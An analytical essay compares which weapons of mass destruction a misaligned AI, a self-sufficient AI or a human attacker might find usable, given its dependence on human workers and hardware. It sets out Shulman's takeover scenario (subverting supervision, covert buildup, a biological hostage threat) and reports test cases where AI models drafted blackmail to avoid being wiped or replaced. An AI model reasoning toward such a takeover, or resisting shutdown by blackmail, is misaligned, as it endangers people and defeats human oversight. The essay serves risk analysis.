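# How Vulnerability to Their Own Weapons Shapes the Choices of AI and Human Attackers

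## What damages people and what damages AI systems

Weapons of mass destruction can kill very large numbers of people or wreck the systems a society depends on, but they differ greatly in what they destroy. A contagious disease attacks living bodies and does nothing to a computer, while the electrical pulse from a nuclear explosion high above the ground can burn out electronics without the people below feeling anything. This difference had limited bearing on who might use which weapon when every possible attacker was human. It matters more now that researchers take seriously the possibility that an artificial intelligence (AI) system could act against the people who built it. Such a system would have no body, so it would stand to lose different things from a person, and different weapons might suit it.

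In the spring of 2020, the COVID-19 pandemic reached both a large hospital and a large data centre in the Italian province of Bergamo, so its effects on the two can be compared. *Bergamo and Covid-19* (Perico, Fagiuoli and colleagues, 2021) describes the hospital, which serves 1.1 million people. The province's first cases were identified on 23 February, but the lockdown did not begin until 9 March. By 28 March the hospital had given 498 of its 779 beds to COVID-19 patients, 92 of them in intensive care. It had closed all but 2 of its 28 operating theatres and moved 70 per cent of its staff doctors to coronavirus units, whatever their specialty. When the intensive-care beds ran out, it sent patients to other hospitals in Italy and abroad. *The COVID-19 Infection in Italy* reports that the virus had also killed 51 doctors and infected 6,414 medical workers by 30 March. In *Health and Care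 Worker Deaths during COVID-19* (2021), the World Health Organization estimated that between 80,000 and 180,000 health and care workers worldwide had died of the disease by May 2021.

Large AI models run in data centres, which are buildings full of networked computers with their own power and cooling equipment. The data centre at Ponte San Pietro, in Bergamo province, is a commercial site that rents out computing. When it opened, the local newspaper, L'Eco di Bergamo, called it the largest in Italy and reported that about a hundred people worked there. On 12 March 2020, three days into the lockdown, its owner Aruba (2020) announced a new network connection at the site. In July, Aruba's *Increased demand for cloud computing services* (2020) reported more business from companies that wanted to keep running through the pandemic. Companies have little reason to mention their troubles in press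 releases, so these two documents show only that the site was open and selling.

Uptime Institute, a firm that certifies and advises data centres, reported a survey of more than 200 operators worldwide in its 2020 post *COVID-19*. Of these, 84 per cent had seen no slowdown or outage that they attributed to the pandemic, 10 per cent had seen a slowdown, and 4 per cent (eight operators) had suffered an outage. The slowdowns probably came mostly from sudden changes in demand or faults in other companies' networks. In *Post-pandemic data centers*, Lawrence (2020) judged the effects on the industry "largely benign". He also raised the possibility of a more serious virus that would make it unsafe for anyone to work on site, which the surveys could not cover. The coronavirus did not affect the machines in Ponte San Pietro, and could have done so only through the hundred or so people who looked after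 them.

### What an AI system physically is

A present-day AI model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model produces useful output. Even a trillion weights, at two bytes each, take up only two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Anyone who has the weights has the model and can make exact copies at little cost. A stored copy needs no electricity.

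The weights do nothing until chips read them, and producing even one word takes an enormous number of multiplications. The chips need steady electrical power, and they need cooling because almost all of that power turns into heat. A network lets many chips work on one model and carries requests in and answers out. Data Center Catalog's *Global Cloud Data Center (IT3)*, a directory entry for the Ponte San Pietro site, lists up to 90 megawatts of power, a duplicate power centre, emergency generators that can carry the full load for 48 hours without refuelling, and armed guards day and night. Other industries make and replace all this equipment. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts the course of AI, named some of what they require in January 2026: mines for very pure quartz, factories that turn the quartz into silicon wafers, the lithography machines that etch wafers into chips, and new power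 stations.

Engineers routinely start and stop running copies of a model, known as instances. When an instance stops, its working memory of the current task may disappear, but the model's weights remain on file and the next instance starts from them. A dead person leaves nothing comparable behind. In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, a 2023 interview by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Carl Shulman, who researches the risks of advanced AI, argued that training constantly creates and destroys instances, so the goals it produces are unlikely to give much weight to the survival of any single one. AIs that wanted to take over could then achieve their objective as long as some copies survived, along with the infrastructure to rebuild. Patel compared this to worker ants, which die readily for the queen that passes on their genes.

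That is an inference about what training tends to produce, and Shulman presents it as likely. Training could still produce an AI that cares about its own continuation. But the second half of his condition holds whatever the AI wants, because surviving copies are useless without chips to run them, and making new chips is a vast industrial undertaking. Copying therefore protects the weights against almost anything but does little to protect the hardware. The hardware is also concentrated, whereas people live nearly everywhere. There are only so many giant server farms, as Shulman points out, and outsiders can identify them.

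### Four weapons and what they damage

People and AI systems are directly vulnerable to a weapon that damages their bodies or hardware, and indirectly vulnerable to one that destroys something they depend on, such as clean water, electricity or repair crews.

A contagious pathogen is a microbe that passes from one person to another, so it can harm far more people than it first infects. It causes illness and death in people but does not infect the hardware that AI systems run on. It also keeps people away from work, whether they are sick, in isolation or afraid to come in.

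A nuclear strike on or near the ground kills people through blast, heat and radiation, and starts fires. It destroys nearby buildings, including data centres, along with the people inside them. Smoke from the fires of a large nuclear war might also cool the climate and ruin harvests far from any target.

An electromagnetic pulse (EMP) is a burst of electromagnetic energy that drives damaging currents through wires and electronics. A nuclear weapon exploded high above the ground produces a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP), which covers a wide area without any blast at the surface. Engineers divide a HEMP into three parts. E1 is fast and threatens electronics, E2 resembles lightning, and E3 is slow and threatens long power lines and the transformers connected to them.

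An attack on the power grid, by whatever means, stops the generation or delivery of electricity. The blackout may last hours if the equipment survives, and much longer if large parts of it need replacing. The loss of power harms both people and data centres.

The four weapons compare as follows. The entries describe mechanisms and rough size, and make no attempt to count casualties.

| Weapon | Direct harm to people | Indirect harm to people | Direct harm to AI hardware | Indirect harm to AI hardware |
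|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contagious pathogen | Large: illness and death | Large: hospitals overflow, essential workers are missing | None | Large while people maintain the hardware and its supplies; small once machines do |
| Nuclear strike | Large: blast, heat, radiation | Large: loss of hospitals, power and food | Large within reach of blast and fire | Large: loss of grid, network links, factories and workers |
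| HEMP | Little | Large: loss of power, water and medicine | Possibly large: E1 can damage electronics | Large: loss of grid power, cooling and spare parts |
| Attack on the power grid | Little | Large if the blackout is long | Little | Large once backup power runs out |

A pathogen does no direct harm to hardware, but it can harm it indirectly by disrupting maintenance. In 2020 almost all data centres delayed maintenance, according to Lawrence, and Uptime Institute points to earlier research that links thin staffing with more failures. A third of the operators it surveyed named a shortage of operations staff as their biggest risk. Parts also arrived late. *More of us are working from home because of coronavirus* (Dave, 2020) quotes a spokeswoman for a firm that maintains power and cooling systems, who said that shipments were taking three times as long as usual and that some systems would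 inevitably need repairs. Lawrence also mentions areas of the United States where grid failures took longer to fix because of staff shortages and pandemic procedures.

None of this had much effect, because COVID-19 left the great majority of workers alive and able to return. A disease that killed most adults would permanently remove repair crews and the staff of power stations and chip factories all at once, so failed parts would not be replaced. How quickly the hardware would fail depends on how much human labour AI needs, but it is hard to dispute that losing these workers would harm AI systems. Operators did respond to the pandemic by trying to need fewer people on site. In Lawrence's survey of July 2020, 90 per cent planned more remote monitoring and 73 per cent planned more automation. But remote monitoring still requires a person at the other end, and somebody has to go in and change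 broken parts.

With a HEMP the pattern is nearly the opposite. The human body has no long conductors in which the pulse could drive a current, so most people in its path would be unhurt at first, except possibly those with electronic implants. The harm would come over the following days and weeks, as water pumps stopped, refrigerated medicines spoiled, pharmacies could not restock, and hospitals ran out of generator fuel. The Bergamo hospital illustrates how much medicine depends on electricity. At the height of the first wave, its oxygen consumption rose from 140 to 680 cubic metres an hour, and Perico and colleagues record that intubated patients on mechanical ventilators came to fill every intensive-care bed. A long blackout that month would have killed many of them.

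The weapon in each row spares one side directly but harms it indirectly. A pathogen harms AI hardware only because people maintain it, so that harm would shrink as machines took over the work. The indirect harm to people would persist, because they will go on needing water, food and medicine, and therefore the power that delivers them.

### Three kinds of attacker

A rogue is a single actor, human or AI, that tries to cause mass destruction against the will of everyone else. Any rogue must consider blowback, the harm that a weapon does to its users or to what they need. It may also face deterrence, which means preventing an attack by threatening the attacker with a loss it wants to avoid. Here, a weapon is usable if the attacker's expected gain from it exceeds the loss it would cause the attacker, including any from retaliation. The same weapon can therefore be usable for one rogue and self-defeating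 for another, and three attackers differ enough in this respect to need separate treatment.

One such attacker is a misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend, that still needs human workers. Every existing AI system depends on people in this way. Cotra wrote in January 2026 that AIs clearly lack the range of abilities they would need to survive with no living humans around. All four weapons could harm the AI that used them, though the pathogen could do so only by harming its workers. Taking control of those workers would not remove the danger. Cotra thinks it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and hold it while still relying on people for key physical tasks. A plague among the people they controlled would then still deprive them of the workers who maintain them.

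A self-sufficient AI system could maintain and replace its hardware, power and supplies without human workers. The term comes from Cotra, whose definition is somewhat stricter. It requires that the AIs could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. For blowback, maintenance and replacement are enough. Cotra's definition also requires the robots and factories to be in place, so an AI intelligent enough to run a power station is not self-sufficient while people still run the power stations. The Sociable, reporting on a study by the research organisation RAND, lists survival without human maintainers among four things an AI would need to pose a true threat of human extinction.

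The boundary between an AI that needs people and one that doesn't is blurred. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee consider a society in which an AI makes the decisions while people with cameras and earpieces do the physical jobs that robots cannot. They disagree widely about how many people that would take. A pathogen would harm an AI in that position less than it would harm today's systems, but it would still do some harm. It would do almost none to a self-sufficient AI. A HEMP would be as dangerous as before, because a self-sufficient AI would still rely on chips and power lines. Cotra lists geomagnetic storms among the threats such an AI would have to guard against. These disturbances from the sun drive slow currents through long power lines, much as the E3 phase of a HEMP does.

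The third is the AI-assisted human attacker, a person or group that uses AI as a tool for an attack. Human losses are the ones that count for this attacker. The attackers can catch the disease they spread, and a HEMP that does not injure them still cuts off the water and medicine they and their families depend on. The AI's hardware is only equipment to them, and losing it matters little if the AI's work is finished before the attack begins.

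## The theoretical argument: attackers avoid weapons that destroy what they need

In his 2023 interview with Patel, Carl Shulman considered what an AI that wanted power could do about the people able to switch it off. He discussed biological weapons because they would threaten those people without damaging the AI's computers. He assumed the AI was far more capable than the systems of 2023 and had already subverted the software that supervised it, and he treated the scenario as one of several plausible routes to a takeover. His reasoning has four steps, some much firmer than others.

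### Shulman's argument

An AI that had just escaped human control would have a great deal of intelligence but hardly any equipment. Shulman expects it to favour projects that depend on knowledge over those that require large stocks of physical things. Among weapons of mass destruction, that points to biological ones, since nuclear weapons require uranium mines and enrichment plants. *AI and Cheap Weapons*, a 2025 essay on the forum LessWrong, makes the same comparison. Expertise is the main obstacle to building a biological weapon, and AI could supply it, whereas a nuclear weapon would still require expensive industrial facilities. Because a HEMP requires a nuclear weapon, an AI without access to a state's arsenal would struggle to produce one, regardless of how it viewed the damage to its own chips.

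People with laboratory experience are less sure about the biological side. In *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, Olvera interviewed biosecurity professionals with decades of laboratory experience and came away reassured that biological weapons are difficult to make and that near-term AI may change that less than many people think. Shulman mentioned that the Soviet programme employed about 50,000 people and, in his view, did not develop very much, which he attributed to the biotechnology of the time. But he was assuming an AI whose biological skills match or exceed those of the best humans, so the interviews bear mainly on how soon the danger could arise. Even if biological weapons were very hard for an AI to make, making them could still be easier than building a nuclear industry.

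The AI's computers would sit in buildings that people could destroy. But if the AI had shown that it could kill most of a country's citizens, Shulman thinks a government that discovered its AI systems were working against it might well hesitate to wreck the server farms, much as it would hesitate to attack a nuclear power. He thinks the threat would hold off countermeasures while the AI built robots and factories that could carry on without people, but would not win control of the world by itself.

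A government might respond with a threat of its own. During the Cold War, each side expected that attacking the other would lead to its own destruction, and many people credit that expectation with preventing a nuclear war. Shulman worried that such a threat might deter an AI much less, since an AI that didn't care about losing individual instances would need only some surviving copies and the means to rebuild.

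To rebuild, the AI would need what Shulman calls a seed, a remote facility with enough equipment to make the tools that make other tools, until an industrial economy has grown back. An AI with several seeds could accept a nuclear war or a plague that killed everyone, because the destruction would only set it back. A seed could be less efficient than today's specialised factories, but it would have to make more parts than it lost to decay. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a seed starts with a thousandth of the equipment the AI wants, adds 30 per cent each year and loses 10 per cent to wear. It would reach full size in about 38 years. If it added only 9 per cent and lost 10, it would shrink to nothing, and the AI would eventually die too.

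Shulman called the seed "a very extreme technological demand", because chip factories alone rely on enormous supply chains. With current technology the rebuilding equipment would have to be very large, and a compact version would depend on inventions that the AI had yet to make. An AI early in its bid for power would have neither the equipment nor the inventions, so this last step does not apply to it.

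Another problem for the early AI is that its hardware is easy to find. Shulman gave the example of a model whose weights fill 80 terabytes. The leading chips of 2023 had 80 or 160 gigabytes of fast memory each, so running one copy would take between 500 and 1,000 of them. A hall full of chips and its power supply are harder to hide than a few disks holding the weights, though Shulman expected that AIs could fit many of their abilities into smaller models.

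For these reasons Shulman thought a takeover would probably begin in secret. An AI that nobody suspected could let people build it more data centres, more robots and perhaps an automated army, and would not need a weapon of mass destruction. Eventually people would give the army an order and it would disobey. An AI that threatened people openly would lose their help while the server farms were most exposed. He thought an AI would make the biological threat only if it had a reason not to wait, such as the risk that people would discover it or that newer AIs with different goals would replace it.

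Later versions of the argument differ in how fully they address the AI's own survival after an attack. In *Ryan Greenblatt on the 4 most likely ways*, an interview recorded in February 2025, Greenblatt, the chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, considered whether an AI that killed almost everyone with a pathogen would ruin itself, since no human hands would remain to build things. He said it would need an independent industrial base, which could consist of robots or of human loyalists it kept alive. He had not worked out how quickly enough robots would become available, how many of them people would destroy in the meantime, or how much force the AI would need against the survivors.

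*AI and Cheap Weapons* says less about this. Its list of actors who might use the most destructive biological agents includes governments seeking a last-resort deterrent, doomsday cults and a misaligned AI, which it describes as having "a natural immunity". The AI's hardware can't be infected, but this description leaves out the people who repair it.

### When a weapon is usable

The usability condition takes one line to write. Let *p* be the chance that an attack achieves its purpose, *G* what that would be worth to the attacker, and *L* the loss that the attacker expects to suffer, retaliation included. The weapon is usable if

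*p* × *G* > *L*

The table below applies this to a pathogen and a HEMP. Its numbers are invented and have no units. The expected gain, *p* × *G*, is 50 for the pathogen and 30 for the HEMP. An expected gain of 50 could mean an even chance of winning something worth 100.

| Attacker | Own loss from pathogen | Pathogen: gain minus loss | Own loss from HEMP | HEMP: gain minus loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
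| Human who wants to live | 80 | −30 | 40 | −10 |
| Human willing to die | 0 | +50 | 0 | +30 |
| AI that needs workers | 90 | −40 | 90 | −60 |
| Self-sufficient AI | 5 | +45 | 60 | −30 |
| Self-sufficient AI with shielded hardware | 5 | +45 | 10 | +20 |

An attacker can use a weapon if the result is positive. With these numbers, the human who wants to live and the AI that needs workers should avoid both weapons, while the human willing to die could use either. The self-sufficient AI could use the pathogen, but it would have to shield its hardware before using the HEMP.

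Some of these results would hold for almost any numbers. An attacker with nothing to lose finds a weapon usable whenever it offers any gain at all. The self-sufficient AI's loss from a pathogen could grow almost tenfold before the result changed. Other results are fragile. The human who wants to live avoids the HEMP by a margin of only 10, so a slightly more ambitious attacker, or one with a well-stocked refuge, would find it usable. The AI that needs workers has wide margins, but they depend on how much it wants to win. If success were worth 1,000 to it, a one-in-eight chance would give an expected gain of 125, which exceeds the loss of 90. Needing people gives an AI a strong reason not to kill them, but a large enough gain could outweigh it.

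The direction in which the losses change is more reliable than their size. As machines replace workers, an AI's loss from a pathogen falls towards zero, while its loss from a HEMP falls only partly. Shielding reduces only the loss from the HEMP. In the example, it has to prevent more than half of the loss of 60 before the HEMP becomes usable. Whatever the figures, a self-sufficient AI with unprotected hardware has a reason to prefer the pathogen, and that reason weakens as its shielding improves.

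The loss also depends on what would happen to the attacker if it did nothing. An AI that expected people to delete it next week would have little to lose by attacking, so its *L* would shrink towards that of the human willing to die, even if it still needed workers. Shulman's reasons for an early strike work in this way. An AI that depends on people can therefore still be dangerous if it believes that it is about to lose anyway.

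Theorists of nuclear war use a related condition for a first strike. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on states that race to build advanced AI, sets one out for comparison. Let π be the chance of destroying the enemy's arsenal before it can retaliate, *V* the value of doing so, *D* the damage from retaliation if the strike fails, and *I* a cost that the striker pays either way. Striking pays only if

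*V* > (*I* + (1 − π) × *D*) / π

If *D* is 100 and *I* is 10, both invented values, an attacker with an even chance of success needs a prize worth more than 120 to justify attacking. At a one-in-ten chance, the prize must be worth more than 1,000. The required value rises with the damage, and it rises steeply as success becomes less likely, which is why weapons that can survive a first strike deter so well.

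In that formula the damage falls only on a striker that fails. Blowback can also fall on an attacker whose plan works perfectly: a HEMP that achieved everything its user wanted would still burn out the user's own unshielded chips. It helps to split the loss accordingly. If *B* is blowback and *R* is the retaliation that follows a failed attack, then

*L* = *B* + (1 − *p*) × *R*

Greater skill raises *p* and so reduces the expected retaliation, but it does not change *B*. A human who wants to live has to consider both retaliation and *B*. For a self-sufficient AI with a pathogen, *B* is close to zero, so almost the only remaining deterrent is what survivors could do in return.

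### Threatening with a weapon

An attacker can gain from a weapon without using it, by threatening to use it, and the usability condition does not cover that case. A threat can work if the other side believes it might be carried out. Suppose a government thinks there is a probability *q* that an AI would carry out its threat if the government destroyed the server farms. Let *H* be the harm if the AI did so, and *C* the harm from leaving the server farms alone. The government should hold back if *q* × *H* is greater than *C*. To use invented numbers, if *H* is 1,000 and *C* is 200, any probability above one in five is enough.

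Patel objected that governments would see that the AI is making its threat in order to take over, and that a government should prefer the death of most of its population to the complete loss of power. In the terms above, he was saying that *C* is greater than *H*, in which case the government should strike even if it is certain that the AI will carry out its threat. Shulman replied that the two outcomes look different to the people who have to choose. Striking means near-certain death now, while waiting leaves a chance to catch up, or to find that the AI keeps its promises, even though nobody could check them beforehand.

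Patel's objection is sound if officials are confident about the outcome. In reply, Shulman predicts how they would behave without that confidence, and his prediction seems more likely than Patel's. Governments have often put off accepting a terrible loss in the hope of avoiding it.

According to the figures in the table, an AI that needs workers would lose more than it gained by releasing the pathogen, so its threat to do so would be a bluff. The bluff might still succeed, because people would have trouble telling how much the AI depended on them, and the AI would have a strong reason to hide it. A self-sufficient AI could threaten more convincingly. But Shulman's hostage-taker needs the threat most while it is still building the infrastructure to survive alone, which is also when carrying it out would do the AI the most harm.

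Shulman argued that an AI with copies elsewhere has less to fear from an attack on any one site. But if the AI still needs human workers, those copies also give it a reason to spare its hostages. A government could destroy every server farm but miss a disk with the AI's weights on it, and someone might one day run that disk. If the AI had killed everyone, nobody would be left to do so. Backups therefore make such an AI's threat to kill everyone less believable.

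Shulman also described a selective version of the threat, in which the AI would have a countermeasure to the disease and protect those who surrendered. If enough people surrendered, an AI that depends on human workers could carry out the threat and still keep them. Each person would also have a self-interested reason to surrender before others did. But a few survivors could not run the supply chains for chips and electricity, so the AI would need very large numbers of people with the right skills to surrender in time.

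### Whether people could deter an AI

According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), deterrence succeeds only if the deterring side draws clear red lines and can monitor them. It must also be able and willing to carry out its threat, and the threat must be large enough to matter. Finally, the other party must respond to incentives in the way the deterring side expects.

That work deals with governments that deter other governments, as does most recent writing on AI and deterrence. The recent writing starts from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, which describes a possible standoff called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which major powers refrain from dangerous AI projects because they expect rivals to sabotage them. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that the current proposal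 does not meet the conditions for stable deterrence. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defends the proposal against its critics. Whether or not it would work, the proposal relies on a government's fear of losing an expensive project, and it does not address whether the AI inside the data centre would have similar fears.

The same conditions seem less likely to hold when the party to be deterred is an AI. People could certainly damage it early on, while its server farms are few and easy to identify, but the hostage threat is meant to weaken their will to do so. A loss that would deter a person might be too small to matter to an AI with copies elsewhere. People also couldn't be confident that the AI would respond to the threat of losses as expected, because its developers might not know what goals it had.

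Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), researchers connected with the US nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, argue in *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* that deterrence might not make sense against a powerful AI outside human control. They expect sanctions, legal liability and even force to lose their effect once the AI can copy itself, manipulate information and secure its own computing or energy. But they also describe this AI as self-preserving, so it has something to lose. Their reasons show that people might be unable to carry out a threat against it, but not that it would be indifferent if they could. Those reasons also apply much less before the AI has its own computing and energy.

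Generous and colleagues also point out that an aggressor, human or AI, is deterred only if it thinks someone might identify it. They mention biological weapons whose effects appear slowly as a case where deterrence could fail. In the formula for the loss, this means multiplying *R* by the chance that the victims find out who attacked them. A human who wants to live would still face the blowback, but a self-sufficient AI that expected to remain anonymous would face almost no loss. It would have to give up the hostage threat, though, because that threat requires making a demand.

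Whether AIs care about their own continuation is partly an empirical question, and there is a little evidence. LawAI, a legal research institute, describes tests in which AI models faced being wiped or replaced. The researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 that its reasoning was private, and in that reasoning it wrote that it had to act at once to stop the wipe. It then drafted a blackmail email to a man it hoped would call off the wipe. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 behaved similarly, even when the researchers gave it assurances about its replacement. LawAI takes this behaviour as a sign of intent.

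These results count against the assumption that an AI must be indifferent to being shut down, but they come from staged situations and older models. They also don't settle Shulman's point. A model might resist being wiped because it values that particular copy, or because it expects that nothing else will pursue its goal afterwards. Only the first motive would make the loss of one copy among thousands a serious threat. To distinguish the two, researchers would have to assure the model that identical copies would keep pursuing its goal, then see whether it still resisted.

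*Lessons from the Cold War*, a forum post responding to *Superintelligence Strategy*, suggests that an AI's dependence on people could deter it from killing them. An AI that cannot keep running without humans would destroy itself by killing them, even if nobody retaliated. The post presents this as a possible improvement on the nuclear standoff, which required the victim to strike back and left room for miscalculation. It suggests preserving the dependence by delaying the transfer of critical infrastructure to AI systems, securing the supply of chips, and perhaps designing data centres that cannot operate without human intervention.

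The post concedes that a capable AI might find ways around such measures and that, unlike nuclear weapons, an AI would have goals of its own. Dependence also protects only as many people as the AI needs. An AI that required ten million workers would have no reason of this kind to spare the other eight billion, provided it could harm them without harming the workforce. The measures would also conflict with what companies want. Most of the operators in Lawrence's survey already planned more automation, which is sensible for each of them but gradually removes the protection. Still, dependence is the only form of deterrence discussed here that works without anyone having to make or carry out a threat, and for now it exists without anyone having designed it.

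### Exceptions and complications

The table assigns each kind of attacker a fixed loss, but human attackers can reduce theirs. A vaccine, or a remote place to wait, would protect them from much of a pathogen's direct harm. If that cut the loss from 80 to 45, the weapon would become worth using at the same expected gain of 50. Reducing the loss much further would be hard, because vaccinated people still need food, electricity and hospitals, and the people who provide them might be dead. A small group might wrongly persuade itself that it had solved this problem. Its decision depends on the loss it expects, and that estimate may be badly wrong.

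Some people would give up their own lives but not those of their children, their followers or the nation they claim to fight for. For them *L* is well above zero when the weapon spreads without limit, and much lower when the damage stays in one place. The table's zero for the human willing to die fits only someone who wants everyone dead or does not care who dies. Greenblatt notes that such attacks are hard for humans to carry out for the obvious reason that humans do not want to. He adds that a large human conspiracy has to recruit people it may not be able to trust, whereas AIs might cooperate with one another more easily.

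A human attacker who uses AI is still as vulnerable as any other human, so AI assistance mainly changes the chance of success. If success is worth 100 to someone who would lose 80 whether or not the attack succeeds, that person needs a chance of success above 80 per cent to justify attacking. For someone with nothing to lose, any chance of success is enough, and AI assistance only makes the attack more likely to succeed. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* classes biological weapons and cyberattacks as near-term risks and advanced nuclear arms as a long-term one. Its reasons mainly concern software and barriers to access, rather than what the attacker might suffer.

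Finally, there may be more than one AI. Shulman compared disunited AIs to lions with neighbouring territories. A lion that fights a rival may die, and even if it wins, it has removed only one of many competitors, while those that stayed out of the fight are better off. An AI faction that destroyed itself along with humanity would leave the world to whichever faction survived. A HEMP would endanger every AI with unshielded hardware within its range. A pathogen would leave all the AIs' hardware intact, but any AI that still needed human workers would lose them.

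This affects the chance of success as well as the loss. *Could a Single Rogue AI Destroy Humanity?*, an online essay, distinguishes a single rogue instance from all copies of a model turning against people at once, and argues that the danger from a single instance depends critically on what opposes it. If other AIs are loyal to people, they could help detect and respond to the attack. Even disloyal AIs might resist, since an AI that still needed human workers would have reason to stop another from killing them.

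## Economic and engineering evidence: how far AI systems depend on human workers

The main objection to the claim that biological weapons suit an AI is that the AI would eventually lose its hardware if it killed the workers it still needed.

Nobody seems to have counted the workers AI needs, so for now the evidence has to come from separate parts of the production chain. In a discussion with Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, Cotra guessed that tens of millions of people sustain today's AI systems, and Lee agreed. She would like somebody to map the whole chain, including how much physical work people still do at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the leading AI chips, and then track the number of workers as it shrinks.

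### The chain behind a running model

Keeping a model running despite faults is already mostly a job for software. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta trained a large model on about 16,000 GPUs, the chips on which most AI runs. Over 54 days, training stopped unexpectedly 419 times, about once every three hours, but needed significant manual intervention only three times. *ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on recovering from hardware failures, reports that dealing with failures took up 56 per cent of the training time for an earlier Meta model, OPT-175B. In the Llama 3 run, all lost time came to less than 10 per cent.

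Such software saves the work regularly and restarts it on machines that still function. Somebody has to repair or replace the failed ones. *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling*, by Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, estimates that a cluster of a million chips would have 20 server failures an hour. If replacing a server took a day, 480 spare servers would be enough. If the replacements stopped, the spares would run out in 24 hours and the cluster would begin to shrink.

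*Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) followed 1,168 GPUs at the University of Illinois for 855 days. The servers were available 99.5 per cent of the time, but only with engineers maintaining them. Some faults cleared only after a manual reset or a reboot, and engineers replaced chips that kept failing. One recovery took 23 hours, and one memory fault persisted for 17 days because nobody was monitoring for it. An AI could watch for faults and order many of the reboots itself, but it could not replace a chip without a robot able to open a server and handle the parts.

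Repair records from ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, give a rough idea of how repair work divides between software and physical faults. *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (2026) covers a cluster of more than 1,000 GPUs. Software accounted for 46 per cent of the recorded faults, hardware for 41 per cent, and the building or its environment for 13 per cent. An AI that could fix every software fault would still leave more than half of the recorded faults, although a reset may have cleared some of the hardware faults.

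Network equipment inside a data centre seems more durable than the chips. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites figures from Alibaba, where 0.057 per cent of the links between servers and their local switches fail each month and 0.051 per cent of the switches suffer critical errors. Both rates come to less than 1 per cent a year. Lee points out that the network outside the building depends on people who climb poles to replace fibre-optic cables and crawl through confined spaces to connect them.

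Cooling also needs both control software, which adjusts the pumps and fans, and people, who clean filters, treat the water and mend leaks. Poor cooling probably shortens the life of chips. *SSH-Net* (2026), a statistical study of failures in the American supercomputer Titan, found that GPUs in the top cages of its cabinets were less likely to survive than those in the bottom cages, and heat is a plausible reason.

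Automatic controls on the power grid match generation to demand from second to second and disconnect equipment when something goes wrong. People repair the lines and generators, restart stations that have shut down, and supply the fuel. Gas-fired stations need wells, pipelines and compressors, and coal-fired stations need mines and usually trains. Solar and wind farms need no fuel but still need repairs.

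Lee expects that chip factories, at the far end of the chain, have already automated most routine tasks and still need people largely because machines break. Those people know things that no manual contains, such as which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular fault. If every employee of the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, Lee thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories.

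Cotra answers that companies have a commercial reason to train AI on this kind of knowledge, and that a sufficiently capable AI could work out the rest from textbooks and by trial and error. The training would have to happen while the workers were alive, so it would not help an AI that attacked early. Trial and error could happen after an attack, but only if the AI had working robots and a power supply that kept running despite its mistakes.

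### What the pandemic tested

COVID-19 was the closest thing to a real test of whether this chain can operate with too few people. In the spring of 2020, some grid operators, including New York State's, had control-room crews live at work so that they would not catch the virus outside, and the power stayed on. Data centres also had very few outages, according to Uptime Institute's survey, even though they put off maintenance.

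These measures relied on the rest of the economy, which kept running. A crew living in a control room needs other people to deliver its food and, after some weeks, to take over. Delaying maintenance is safe for a while if somebody eventually does it. The pandemic therefore tested whether skilled staff could keep apart for a few months, but it provides little evidence about what would happen if most of them died.

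The effect of deaths would probably not be proportional to their number either. Suppose a chain has ten links, each with a team of 20 qualified workers, and a link stops if fewer than eight of its team survive. If 99 per cent of people live, as they did in 2020, all ten links will almost certainly keep working. If half of them live, each team has an 87 per cent chance of being large enough, but the chance that all ten teams are large enough is only 24 per cent. If a fifth of them live, each team has about a 3 per cent chance, and the chain will almost certainly stop.

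Those numbers are invented, and the example is too pessimistic in one way, because survivors could move between teams. But it is also too optimistic, because the real chain has far more than ten links and some survivors would stay home to care for their families or avoid infection.

### How quickly the chips would fail

If nobody repaired anything, the chips themselves would fail fairly slowly. A common estimate is about 9 per cent a year, which Shilov extrapolated from Meta's Llama 3 training run in *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short*. The run used 16,384 GPUs and had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of these, and faults in the GPUs' memory caused another 72. These 220 faults amount to 1.3 per cent of the chips in 54 days, or about 9 per cent in a year.

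Meta was counting interruptions, however, and a chip that stops a training run may work again after a reset. The permanent loss could be well below 9 per cent. It could also be higher, because chips may fail more often as they age. Taking 9 per cent as an assumption, the share of chips still working after *t* years is

(1 − 0.09)^*t*

This gives 62 per cent after five years and 39 per cent after ten. The table shows how much the result depends on the assumed rate. In the second row, every interruption in Meta's run counts as a dead chip. The last two rows use IBM's figures, as cited in *ReviveMoE*. IBM reported hardware failures of 2 to 5 per cent a month in its AI systems, and many of these failures required a repair by the vendor.

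| Assumed loss without repair | Left after 1 year | Left after 5 years | Left after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% a year | 91% | 62% | 39% |
| 17% a year | 83% | 39% | 16% |
| 2% a month | 78% | 30% | 9% |
| 5% a month | 54% | 5% | 0.2% |

IBM's figures probably include many faults that did not destroy a chip, so the bottom row is best read as a pessimistic limit. Data from Titan suggest a lower failure rate. Over years of service, about 22 per cent of its 19,319 GPUs had a first failure of either of the two main kinds that *SSH-Net* analyses, though these were older chips that drew much less power.

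Shilov also reports a claim that heavily used GPUs last only one to three years. The claim deserves little weight because Shilov could not verify who made it, and the blogger Goedecke traced it to an anonymous investor quoting an anonymous Google architect.

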